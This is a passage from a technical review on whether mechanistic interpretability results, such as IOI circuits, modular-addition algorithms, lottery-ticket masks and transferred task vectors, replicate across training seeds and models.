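Heads that attend strongly to the previous token emerged around step 1,000 in all four model sizes, after about 2 billion tokens of training. Trott recorded the highest previous-token attention score in each network at each checkpoint, and a single curve fitted to all 36 runs explained 95% of the variation in these scores. In larger models, the rise began slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

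The runs clearly develop these heads in the same phase of training, but the data can't show that they agree to within a few hundred steps. Trott used 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 steps. The gap between checkpoints roughly doubles each time up to step 1,000, and the later gaps are much larger. Also, most of the variation that the curve explains is the difference between low scores before the rise and high scores after it.

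The location of the heads was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Their location varied more across model sizes, though they tended somewhat toward the middle layers.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found the same split between layers 3 and 4 for heads that seem to help with ambiguous words. "Lamb", for example, can mean an animal or its meat, but in "marinated lamb" it means the meat. They looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous noun to the clarifying word. To measure how well each model distinguished the meanings, they also compared human ratings of how related the meanings were with the distances between the model's internal vectors for the noun in different sentences.

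In the main 14-million-parameter run, head 2 of layer 3 gave 76% of its attention to the clarifying word on average. Rivière and Trott examined the nine other seeds at all 154 checkpoints. The head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half of these seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. In either layer, its attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The models' ability to distinguish meanings also changed sharply at similar points in every seed.

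Every run has a highest-scoring head, so finding one in all nine runs proves little. Its location is more informative. The head is in layer 3 or 4 in all nine runs, though not always in layer 3. These models have six layers of four heads each. If the layer were random in each run, all nine heads would fall within some pair of neighboring layers only about once in 4,000 times. A researcher who chose this two-layer range after seeing these results would have to test it on new runs.

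The two studies may not be independent evidence, because they may have found many of the same heads. In the original sentences, the clarifying word always comes right before the noun, so any 1-back head would score highly. Rivière and Trott checked this in the main run by inserting words between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 2 of layer 3 then attended mainly to the last inserted word, so it is probably a 1-back head. Head 1 in that layer still attended to "friendly", which suggests a more specific role, but that role did not extend to sentences where a verb clarified the noun. Rivière and Trott did not repeat these checks on the nine seeds, so we don't know whether the more specific head also recurs.

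Rivière and Trott tested whether heads 1 and 2 matter in the smaller model's main run. They disabled the heads' attention, separately and together, by setting their query and key weights to zero, and did the same to the layer's other two heads as a control. Disabling the target heads lowered the model's score by about 21% of its original value more than disabling the control heads did. In the main 410-million-parameter run, disabling the best candidates had only a tiny effect on average, and no detectable effect in the layer that distinguished meanings best. Rivière and Trott suggest that other heads in the larger model do similar work, since it has 384 heads and the smaller one has 24.

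These are the only ablations in the study. The evidence from the other seeds consists of attention patterns, as does all of Trott's evidence on 1-back heads. These patterns show that heads with the same behavior recur at about the same time and in nearly the same layers, but not that the models depend on them to the same extent.

### How many components have a counterpart?

The neuron studies report the share of neurons that passed a test. The figures for image classifiers come from one pair of networks, and those for GPT-2 are averages over four comparisons.

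| Units | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, layer 1 | Correlation above 0.5 | 83% |
| Image classifier, layer 4 | Correlation above 0.5 | 8% |
| GPT-2 small, all neurons | Excess correlation above 0.5 | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 medium, all neurons | Excess correlation above 0.5 | 1.3% |

The test for GPT-2 was harder to pass because Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline and Li and colleagues did not, so their results are not evidence that image classifiers converge more than language models do. Convergence also varied considerably between layers of the same image classifier, and an average over all of GPT-2's layers could hide similar differences.

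No such share exists for attention heads. An average cosine similarity of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of heads have a counterpart. The layer could contain eight heads that all match moderately well, or a few near-perfect matches and several poor ones. Bali and colleagues found that all the heads had similar stability in some layers, while stability varied from head to head in others.

The tests also differ in how much of a component they cover. A neuron's activity is everything it contributes to the rest of the network except the fixed direction in which it writes. A head's attention pattern shows only where it gets its information, so two heads with opposite effects on the output can still match perfectly. The test is therefore easier for heads than for neurons, and the higher scores for heads are not evidence that they are the better unit for a localization.

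The evidence is mixed on whether capabilities depend on the shared components. Universal neurons have large weights, which suggests that they are useful, and ablations by Nandan and colleagues suggest that they are essential, although those ablations lack a proper control. For attention heads, Bali and colleagues found a weak tendency in later layers for shared heads to matter less. Both studies measured damage to prediction in general, so neither shows which components a particular capability depends on.

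These results allow only a rough prediction for the heads that identify indirect objects in GPT-2 small. The four heads that signal which name to avoid (the repeated one) are in the eighth and ninth of the model's twelve layers, 67% and 75% of the way through, within the range where Bali and colleagues found the least stable layers. The three name-copying heads are in the tenth and eleventh layers, at 83% and 92%, just beyond that range. If the pattern for general text also holds for this task, the name-copying heads should match more closely across seeds than the heads that signal which name to avoid.

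## Results for whole circuits

A capability such as indirect object identification (IOI) depends on several heads working together, so counting matching heads and neurons can't show whether a whole circuit recurs. He and colleagues ran the closest direct test, searching for the heads that carry the answer in GPT-2 small and in the five Stanford models of the same size. The Stanford models share one training recipe and differ from one another only in seed.

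### The same task in five seeds

He and colleagues used the swap test described earlier. It replaces the last-token outputs of a few heads with their outputs on a second prompt that repeats the other name. The swap succeeds if the model then prefers the second prompt's answer.

In each model, they picked the 14 heads that shifted the answer most when swapped individually, then tested all 16,384 subsets of these heads on 2,048 prompt pairs. A subset was sufficient if swapping it changed the answer on more than 90% of the pairs. The last three columns show how often swapping the best subset of each size changed the answer.

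| Model | Task accuracy | Smallest sufficient set | Best single head | Best two | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 8.4, 10.10 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 8.0, 10.7 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 8.7, 10.5 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 8.6, 10.0 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
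| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 8.7, 9.0 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% |

Two heads are enough in every seed model. He et al. also tested all 10,296 pairs among each model's 144 heads, and only the pair in the table passed. A search can return different circuits for one network if several work equally well, but here only one pair did, so the search can't have created the differences between seeds.

Head indices match across seeds about as often as chance predicts. Only one of the ten pairs of seeds shares a head (8.7, in seeds 81 and 777). All five seeds have a head in layer 8, which gives ten pairs of heads that could match, and four have one in layer 10, which gives six more. If each head's position within its layer were random, each pair would have a 1 in 12 chance of matching, for an average of about 1.3 matches.

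The heads' depth in the network replicated across these five runs, but their position within a layer did not. Every pair has one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. About 11% of random pairs from the upper half of the network fit this pattern, and five random pairs would all fit it about once in 55,000 times. That figure somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because the pattern was identified from the same five pairs.

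The three heads in GPT-2 small's set are among the four that signal which name to avoid, and none of them copies names. A likely explanation is that swapping this signal redirects all the copying heads in later layers at once, including the backups, whereas swapping a few copying heads leaves others to copy the original answer.

In the seed models, the layer 8 head is at the depth of GPT-2 small's signalling heads and the other head is at the depth of its copying heads, so each pair may consist of one signalling head and one copying head. The swaps can't confirm this, because they measure whether heads carry the answer, not what the heads attend to or write. The role tests from the original IOI study could help check it, for example by measuring whether a head's output favors the name it attends to.

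A head's index does not reliably indicate its role in another training run. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 suppresses the correct answer, while in seed 49 the head with the same index is one of the two mainly responsible for producing it.

GPT-2 small also shouldn't count as a sixth seed, because its training data and architecture differ from those of the Stanford models. The Stanford models were trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and their attention layers also divide the attention scores in layer l by l + 1. The training recipe or the architecture, rather than the seed, may explain why GPT-2 small needs three heads instead of two.

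### Circuit size and the cutoff

The choice of 90% doesn't affect the main comparison much. At any cutoff from 48% to 90%, each seed model needs two heads and GPT-2 small needs three. At 95%, seeds 21, 81 and 777 still need two, while seeds 49 and 343 need three. GPT-2 small needs four, at least among the 14 heads tested.

To see how much the size varies within one run, He and colleagues tested seed 21 at several checkpoints. Between steps 200,000 and 400,000, the best pair succeeded on 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3% of the prompt pairs, so the size at the 95% cutoff went from two to three and back to two. Task accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. The size changed only because the success rate, which varied by less than three percentage points, crossed the cutoff.

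The final success rates of the five seeds differ by seven points, more than seed 21 fluctuated late in training. The seeds therefore probably differ in how completely two heads carry the answer. But this is a difference of degree, and describing it as "two heads" versus "three heads" exaggerates it.

The 30 recurrent networks that track odd and even counts also varied in circuit size, from two to four units, though all were equally accurate. Each network has only six hidden units, so the researchers could test every subset. Whether a count is odd or even is a yes-or-no fact, so one unit could in principle store it, but no network stored it reliably in just one.

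### How starting weights can choose the circuit

Symmetry explains why a circuit can form in any head in a layer, but not why the same circuit might form in different layers in two runs, since layers are not interchangeable. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies a small model in which this happens.

The model had to continue a repeated pair of tokens. Given "a b c d a", the right answer is "b". Two heads in different layers can do this together as an induction circuit. The earlier head attends to the previous token, so the position of "b" also contains the information that "a" came before it. At the second "a", the later head attends to the position with this information and copies its token, "b", as the answer.

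A model with three layers and one head per layer can form three circuits, which use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied two starting values and recorded which circuit the model formed. One value sets how strongly layer 2 reads information from layer 1, and the other sets how strongly layer 3 reads information from layer 2.

The obvious prediction is that a circuit wins if its own connections start out strong. This worked for only one of the three:

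- The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when its own connection started out strong.
- The circuit in layers 1 and 3 did better when the connection between layers 1 and 2 started out strong, although it doesn't use that connection.
- The circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed a strong start for its own connection and also for the one between layers 2 and 3.

Musat and colleagues explain the last result as an indirect effect. A strong connection between layers 2 and 3 strengthens the circuit that uses it. That circuit suppresses the one in layers 1 and 3, which allows the circuit in layers 1 and 2 to dominate. The training curves of 12 seeds seem to fit this explanation.

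The boundaries between starting regions also differed in sharpness. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 had sharp boundaries with both others, because it uses the same layers in incompatible ways. For example, its layer 2 head has to attend to the previous token, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs that head to find a match. Near such a boundary, a tiny change in the starting weights produces a different circuit. The boundary between the other two circuits was gradual, since both need the layer 1 head to do the same thing. A run that starts near it may end up with a blend of the two, and then ablating either later head alone might do little damage.

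So even a claim about depth can fail to replicate in this model, and the failure would reflect a real difference in the circuit's location. Yet depth varied little across the five seeds in the IOI experiment, possibly because those models have 12 heads per layer. If a circuit grows from whichever head has the best start, each layer effectively gets the best of 12 random draws, which varies less from run to run than a single draw does. This is a guess, but adding heads to each layer of the small model could test it.

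The small model is also much simpler than GPT-2. It has no MLP layers, its token vectors are all perpendicular, and the matrices that determine what each head copies stay fixed during training. Musat and colleagues argue that their theory extends to more realistic transformers, but the map of winning circuits comes from the small model.

Some competition between circuits depends on the data, so its outcome should repeat from seed to seed. In a two-layer version of the model, certain tokens usually appeared with the same partner, so the model could memorize the pair and ignore the context. Memorization developed first and took away much of the training signal for induction. Musat and colleagues proved that the remaining share of the signal is approximately

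f_r + (1 − f_r) · f_v,

where f_r is the share of rare tokens, which the model can't memorize, and f_v is how often a common token appears with an unusual partner. If f_r is 0.1 and f_v is 0.2, the share is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.28. Two runs on the same data have the same f_r and f_v, so we should expect a delay in both.

### Group operations

Chughtai and colleagues could compare networks trained on group composition against a list of possible solutions. A group is a set of operations that one can perform in sequence, and their main example was the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must identify the single rearrangement c that has the same effect as performing both.

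Their proposed algorithm relies on representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). It has three steps:

1. Convert a and b to the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply these to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. The trace is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

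Hours on a clock are a simple case. Each hour corresponds to a rotation, and adding two hours means performing both rotations. The trace is 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between the computed answer and the candidate c, so it is highest when θ is zero.

Every finite group has a finite number of basic representations, and a network can use any subset of them. The group of 120 rearrangements has six, besides the trivial one that assigns 1 to everything. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed most closely, two of the six explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One records only whether a rearrangement is even or odd, and the other uses 4 × 4 matrices. Replacing the logits with a combination of these two lowered the test loss by 70%, so the remaining variance contributed nothing useful.

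Networks trained from different seeds differed in which representations they formed, how many, and in what order. In the main network, the even–odd representation appeared around epoch 250 and the other around epoch 50,000.

This is a more serious failure of replication than a relabelled head. Each group of neurons in these networks works with one representation. Suppose a researcher finds the group in run A that handles even and odd rearrangements. If run B never learned that representation, it has no matching group, even though both networks solve the task with the same algorithm. The researcher could replicate only a looser claim, such as that each group of neurons multiplies the matrices of some representation on the list.

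Others dispute the algorithm itself. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that together make up a group. McCracken and colleagues consider this a refutation of the claim that networks learn the representation algorithm for every group. If they are right, the possible solutions listed earlier were all versions of the wrong algorithm. A proposed algorithm may therefore match many trained networks in detail without settling what mechanism they share.

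### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition has produced a similar dispute. In this task, a network gives the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number n. With n = 12, as on a clock, 9 + 5 gives 2. Trained networks tend to arrange the numbers in a circle, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that report this. The number a sits at the angle 2πfa/n, where f is a whole number called the frequency. When f is 1, the numbers go around the circle in their usual order, while other frequencies place consecutive numbers several steps apart.

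In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described two ways to get from these circles to the sum. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles. On a 12-hour circle, 2 is at 60° and 4 is at 120°, so their sum is at 180°, which is 6. Adding the angles requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. For 2 and 4, this point lies in the 90° direction, and doubling the angle gives 180° again. A network can do this with absolute values, which are easy for ReLU neurons to compute. However, the points for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, average to the center of the circle, which contains no information about their sum. The closer two numbers are to being opposite, the weaker the signal, so the network needs several circles with different frequencies.

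Zhong and colleagues associated the clock algorithm with transformers that learn their attention patterns and the pizza algorithm with transformers that have fixed, uniform attention. The architecture changed along with the starting weights, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the seed. Still, it was a prominent example of networks that apparently learned different mechanisms from the same data.

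Two studies from 2025 dispute that example. McCracken and colleagues relabelled the inputs so that every neuron had a frequency of 1, and found that neurons from clocks, pizzas and networks without attention then looked much alike. They propose that all these networks use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, several remainders together identify a number: 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of likely candidates, and several together identify the right one. The theory predicts that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of n is enough, and the trained networks fitted this closely.

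In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) tested whether clocks occur in practice. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the shape of each group's activity over all input pairs. Under the pizza algorithm, this shape should be a filled disc. Transformers with learned attention also produced discs, including a supposed clock that Zhong and colleagues had trained and released.

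They also recorded which input pair each neuron responded to most strongly in 703 trained networks. (An appendix gives 703 as the number for each of four architectures.) In both kinds of transformer, this was usually a pair in which the two numbers were equal or close. On a measure of how much architectures differ in this respect, the two transformers were only 0.024 apart, while a simple network that adds the two input vectors was 0.097 from one and 0.124 from the other.

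In one architecture, which placed the two input vectors side by side instead of adding them, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the neurons' activity formed a torus, a doughnut-like surface, instead of a disc. Unlike the disc, the torus has no weak spot for numbers that are far apart on the circle. The researchers still count it as the same kind of solution, because a particular projection of the torus produces the disc. They argue that universality could therefore still be true.

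On this reading, every network combines circles of several frequencies, so the mechanism replicates across seeds and architectures. On a stricter reading, discs and tori are two mechanisms because they process the same input pairs differently. The reanalysis is most convincing about the two transformers, since the original models lacked the supposed difference. Whether discs and tori count as one algorithm depends partly on how "algorithm" is defined.

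Neither reading implies that a localization to a particular frequency will replicate. If n is prime, multiplying all the numbers by the same factor leaves the addition task unchanged but turns one frequency into another. The exchangeability argument for heads therefore applies to frequencies too, as long as the starting weights are drawn the same way for every number. When n is 59, there are 29 possible frequencies. Two runs that each use five of them will share 25/29, or about 0.9, on average, and will share none about 36% of the time. The neurons that handle a given frequency in run A will often have no counterpart in run B.

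### Heads that change while the algorithm persists

The heads that make up a circuit can also change during a single run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for IOI and three other tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used one run at each size, so they mainly compared circuits across training time and model size rather than across seeds.

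In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, which had learned to continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", also lost its role late in training, just as head 11.0 took over. The model's performance on the tasks remained stable throughout. A claim about a specific head can therefore become false as training continues, even with the same seed.

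To test whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided the IOI circuit into three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to signal which name to avoid, and a third group promotes the right name or suppresses the wrong one. At each checkpoint, they selected the heads that did each job and measured what share of the step's total effect came from them. For the second step, for example, they divided the effect of ablating the signalling heads' input to the copying heads by the effect of ablating the input from all earlier heads.

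The heads that promote or suppress names accounted for more than 70% of the effect at the last step, and the heads selected for the other steps generally accounted for more than 50%. None of these shares changed dramatically when heads changed roles, and the results were similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the main steps persist. But if a share is only a little over 50%, other heads produce nearly half of the effect, and that part of the mechanism could change without affecting the conclusion.

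The circuits also differed between models. Heads that directly detect duplicate names appeared in the larger models' circuits but not in the 160-million-parameter model's. Larger models tended to have larger circuits. In GPT-2 small, heads that suppress names that earlier layers predicted lower the score of the right answer. Tigges and colleagues found that such heads help in Pythia, where they mainly suppress the repeated name.

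These results give some reason to expect agreement across seeds. Checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and much of their history, so their agreement is weak evidence about a new run. Similarity between models of different sizes is more relevant because they can't share starting weights, but a single run per size can't show how often the algorithm would recur if the same model were trained again. Researchers could now apply the same role tests to the extra Pythia seeds of van der Wal and colleagues. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, with more possible solutions, may show less agreement.

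### Testing for a shared algorithm

All these comparisons require someone to work out the algorithm first. Sun and Toneva's method, described earlier, avoids this by comparing the activity of variants of the two models. Before using it on language models, they tried it on transformers whose algorithms they knew.

The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for this, four that sort the list and two that count, and converted them into transformers. They made 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Scores were high between variants of the same program, while the average score between sorting and counting programs was 0.01. The method can therefore recognize the same algorithm in different weights, as a comparison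 across seeds requires.

The results for IOI were less clear. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model and compared their activity on 200 sentences. Similarity scores between the GPT-2 and Pythia families were low on average, but Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva could only suggest that the name-copying heads might have something in common. Testing several seeds of each model would show whether these similarities hold across training runs or only for the particular runs compared.

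The method could also miss a shared algorithm. It measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activity into the other's. Suppose two networks solve modular addition by combining circles, but with entirely different frequencies. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full set of inputs, so no linear transformation can turn one network's circles into the other's. These networks would probably get a low score, which would look like evidence of two algorithms, although on McCracken and colleagues' reading they share one. Researchers can fix this for modular addition by relabelling the inputs first, but nobody knows whether the IOI algorithm has similar variants, or how to translate between them.

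## Results for individual weights and weight updates

Claims about individual weights are harder to transfer between runs than claims about neurons or heads. A single query weight in an attention head has no counterpart in another run, so ordinary ReLU networks are a better place to start. Reordering and rescaling their neurons leaves zero weights at zero, so a mask can keep its meaning in another run if each entry moves with the two neurons it connects. The main experiments on masks across runs use ReLU image classifiers.

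### Lottery tickets

In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. It holds that a randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that can match the full network's accuracy in no more steps when trained alone from the same starting weights. To find one, a researcher trains the full network, removes the weights that ended up closest to zero, resets the rest to their starting values and repeats. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, about 11% are left after ten rounds.

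Tickets are a broad kind of localization, in which certain connections, with certain starting values, are claimed to be enough to learn everything the network was trained to do. If tickets replicated by index, pruning a second run would keep many of the same connections.

Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, tested this with a small convolutional network and a larger one, ResNet18, using Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They drew five sets of starting weights and ran the pruning procedure five times on each set, without controlling other randomness such as the choice of batches. This gave ten pairs of tickets to compare for each set.

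If every ticket keeps half of a layer's weights, two unrelated tickets share half of their entries on average. In the small Fashion-MNIST network, the overlaps were scattered around 50% in every layer. About 7 to 10% of a ticket's weights appeared in all five tickets from the same starting weights, compared with (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, expected by chance. About 2 to 3% of all weights appeared in none of the five, compared with (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, expected by chance. Tickets from different starting weights also overlapped at the chance level.

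Grosse and Backes then fixed part of the remaining randomness, though they don't specify which part. The table shows overlaps between tickets that keep half the weights, so the overlap expected by chance is always 50%. Every comparison is between runs that were meant to have the same starting weights.

| Layer | Same task, other randomness free | Same task, partly fixed | Different tasks, partly fixed |
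|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40–65% | 57–88% | 52–65% |
| 2 | 45–55% | 55–80% | about 50% |
| 3 | about 50% | 65–82% | 50–55% |
| 4 | about 50% | 65–77% | 53–65% |
| 5 | 45–55% | 70–90% | 53–65% |

The middle column comes from a version of the network with different layer sizes, so small differences between columns mean little. The last column compares Fashion-MNIST tickets with tickets for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In several layers, the tickets overlapped more than expected by chance, even though only one network in each pair had learned to recognize clothing.

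### Overlap from a shared start

Overlap between tasks can arise simply because pruning keeps large weights, and a weight that starts large often ends large. Suppose two runs share four starting weights and train on different tasks:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| After task 1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| After task 2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

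Keeping the larger half of the weights selects weights 1 and 2 in both runs, so the masks overlap perfectly. But task 1 changed weights 3 and 4 most, and task 2 changed weights 2 and 4 most. The masks mainly reflect which weights were large before training. As with circuits, the overlap between different tasks is therefore a better baseline than the overlap between random masks.

Grosse and Backes also measured the rank correlation between the initial and final values of each ticket's weights. With randomness partly fixed, the correlation was above 0.65 in every layer of the small Fashion-MNIST network, which fits this explanation. In ResNet18 it was positive but mostly much lower.

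However, the same correlations in the small network were scattered around zero when randomness was free. This is hard to explain, because a fixed batch order is just one of the orders that a free run might have drawn, so fixing it shouldn't make a run's final weights more similar to its own starting weights. One possibility is that the free runs did not begin from the recorded starting weights, for example because the software drew new ones. The outputs are consistent with this, since networks with supposedly identical starts were slightly less alike than networks with different starts. If so, the first column of the table describes fully independent runs, where symmetry already predicts chance overlap, and it is not evidence that runs with the same starting weights produce unrelated tickets.

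Two tickets that overlap only at chance level when compared by index could still be the same ticket with its neurons reordered. Grosse and Backes reject this explanation because no two tickets gave identical outputs. That rules out only an exact match after reordering, which nobody would expect between real runs. The tickets could match approximately, and testing this requires matching their neurons first.

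### Moving a mask to a new network

Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*. A ticket's mask was known to work poorly with new starting weights, and they suspected this was because the mask was in the wrong order for the new network.

They trained two full networks, A and B, from different starting weights and pruned A to get a mask. Then they matched the neurons of A and B by their activity and reordered the mask accordingly. If M_ℓ is the mask for layer ℓ and P_ℓ is the reordering of that layer's neurons, the new mask is

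M′_ℓ = P_ℓ M_ℓ P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ.

Suppose A's mask keeps the connection from neuron 3 in one layer to neuron 5 in the next. If these neurons correspond to neurons 8 and 2 in B, the reordered mask keeps the connection from neuron 8 to neuron 2.

Finally, they returned B's weights to an early point in training instead of the random start, which is called rewinding, then applied the mask and trained only the remaining weights. They compared the reordered mask with the unchanged one and with the original ticket, which is A's mask on A's own rewound weights. The table shows test accuracy with 90% of the weights removed and the rest rewound to epoch 25. The last column gives the share of the accuracy gap between the unchanged mask and the original ticket that reordering closed.

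| Network and data | Unchanged mask | Reordered mask | Original ticket | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 90.0% | 91.4% | 45% |
| Same, 16 times as wide | 95.7% | 96.1% | 96.2% | 85% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 59.4% | 61.3% | 65.2% | 33% |
| Same, 16 times as wide | 79.4% | 80.6% | 82.1% | 43% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 86% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 64.8% | 66.4% | 70.7% | 27% |

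The reordered mask did better in every row. Both masks keep the same number of weights in each layer, so the improvement must come from which connections they keep. This is good evidence that some of a mask's arrangement carries over to an independent run, but at different indices.

On ImageNet, though, the reordered mask's accuracy was still 4.4 percentage points below the original ticket's. When 80% or 95% of the weights were removed instead, reordering the mask closed almost the same share of the gap (28% and 27%). The 85% figure for the wide CIFAR-10 network is very uncertain, because the whole gap was only about half a percentage point and the original ticket's accuracy varied by about as much between runs.

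Adnan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to imperfect matching. On ImageNet, they matched neurons using only a small part of the training data, and the loss barrier between the matched networks was higher than on the smaller datasets. In wider networks, the barrier was lower and the reordered mask came closer to the original ticket's accuracy. But the unchanged mask also came closer, so width may make the exact choice of connections less important. The gap could also reflect connections in A that have no counterpart in B, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell this apart from bad matching. A more direct test of location would be to count how many entries the reordered mask shares with a mask found by pruning B itself.

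The gain also depended on rewinding. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, applying the masks to B's random starting weights gave 88.5% with the unchanged mask and 88.6% with the reordered one, a difference within the noise. There was less room for improvement, because even the original ticket reached only 89.5% from its own random start. Adnan and colleagues showed that a mask can carry over to a partly trained network, but their evidence that it carries over to untrained weights is much weaker.

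They compared ensembles, which are groups of networks whose predictions are combined, and found that similar masks don't make networks behave alike. They trained five networks from different starting weights, each with its own reordered copy of A's mask. On CIFAR-10, pairs of these networks disagreed on 10.7% of their predictions on average, compared with 9.3% for five networks with separately found masks. So a second run may have learned a rather different function even if it has the same pattern of connections after matching.

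### Moving a fine-tuning update

Fine-tuning offers another way to localize a skill in the weights. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gives the task vector,

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base,

which lists how much each weight changed. If the same positions store the same skill in a separately pretrained model, adding τ to that model's weights should give it the skill. If matching positions store it, adding a suitably reordered τ should work.

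Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* with two versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The versions had the same architecture but different pretraining datasets, so this is a harder test than a change of seed. Their method, TransFusion, pairs the attention heads of the two models, then reorders the coordinates within each pair. The table shows how accuracy changed when they added the update at full strength. The tasks were classifying satellite images, textures, traffic signs and house numbers. Before the update, the second model's accuracy on these tasks was 43 to 49%.

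| Update added to the second model | Satellite images | Textures | Traffic signs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −7.62 | −0.15 | −5.39 | −22.00 |
| Reordered by Git Re-Basin | +0.95 | −0.91 | +0.76 | +0.79 |
| Reordered by TransFusion | +4.95 | +0.21 | +1.10 | +3.64 |

For satellite images and house numbers, adding the unchanged update lowered accuracy on an unrelated image test by about 16 points. With TransFusion's reordering, accuracy on that test fell by at most half a point. The reordered update still transferred only a little of the skill.

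A variant of TransFusion that reordered all parts except the heads gained 2.22 points on satellite images, 0.71 on traffic signs and 0.24 on house numbers. Nearly all of the full method's gain on house numbers therefore depended on pairing the heads, but a large part of its gains on satellite images and traffic signs remained without that step.

*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, compares these gains with ordinary fine-tuning of the second model. Here the second model was a CLIP version pretrained on yet another dataset. It classified 49.4% of satellite images correctly before any update, 50.1% with TransFusion and 98.7% after its own fine-tuning. The reordered update therefore closed about 1% of the gap, and about 6% on house numbers, the best of the five tasks. The unchanged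 update did little harm this time, probably because the researchers chose its strength on validation data and could scale a harmful update down to almost nothing.

These shares are much smaller than for masks, but the two tests aren't equivalent. After receiving a mask, the network still trains on the task and can adapt to connections in the wrong places, whereas an update has to work immediately. The CLIP models also differed in their training data, and TransFusion only reorders coordinates, so it can't undo a transformer's continuous symmetries. The poor transfer is therefore only weak evidence that the second model would store the skill in a truly different way.

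### Filtering the update by sign

The follow-up study also describes GradFix, a method that seems to transfer far more of the skill without matching neurons. It keeps only the entries of the first model's update that point in a useful direction for the second model.

To test an ideal case, the researchers fine-tuned the second model and kept only the entries of the first model's update whose signs matched the corresponding entries in the second model's own update. Average accuracy on the five tasks rose from 54.5% to 85.7%, compared with 94.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers take this as evidence that the directions of weight changes transfer between pretrained models.

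But this filter would also make an unrelated update useful. If the first update is random noise, about half of its entries have the right sign by chance, and the filter keeps those. If the entries of both updates are normally distributed, filtering raises the cosine similarity between the noise and the true update from about zero to about 0.45. In this example, the information about the skill comes from the second model's own fine-tuning.

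The practical version replaces those signs with an estimate from a few labeled examples. For each weight, the estimate is the direction of change that would reduce the loss on most of the examples. With one example per class, average accuracy reached 64.5%. When the researchers instead gave every entry the estimated sign and kept only the sizes from the first model, accuracy was 64.2%, so the first model's signs added almost nothing.

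The sizes of the changes in the first model's update may still have helped, perhaps by showing which layers to change most. GradFix beat fine-tuning on the same few examples, by a large margin on a set of language tasks (58.5% against 42.3%). A comparison with filtered noise of the same size in each layer would show whether the first model's update contributed anything specific to individual weights.

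### Moving the effect instead of the weights

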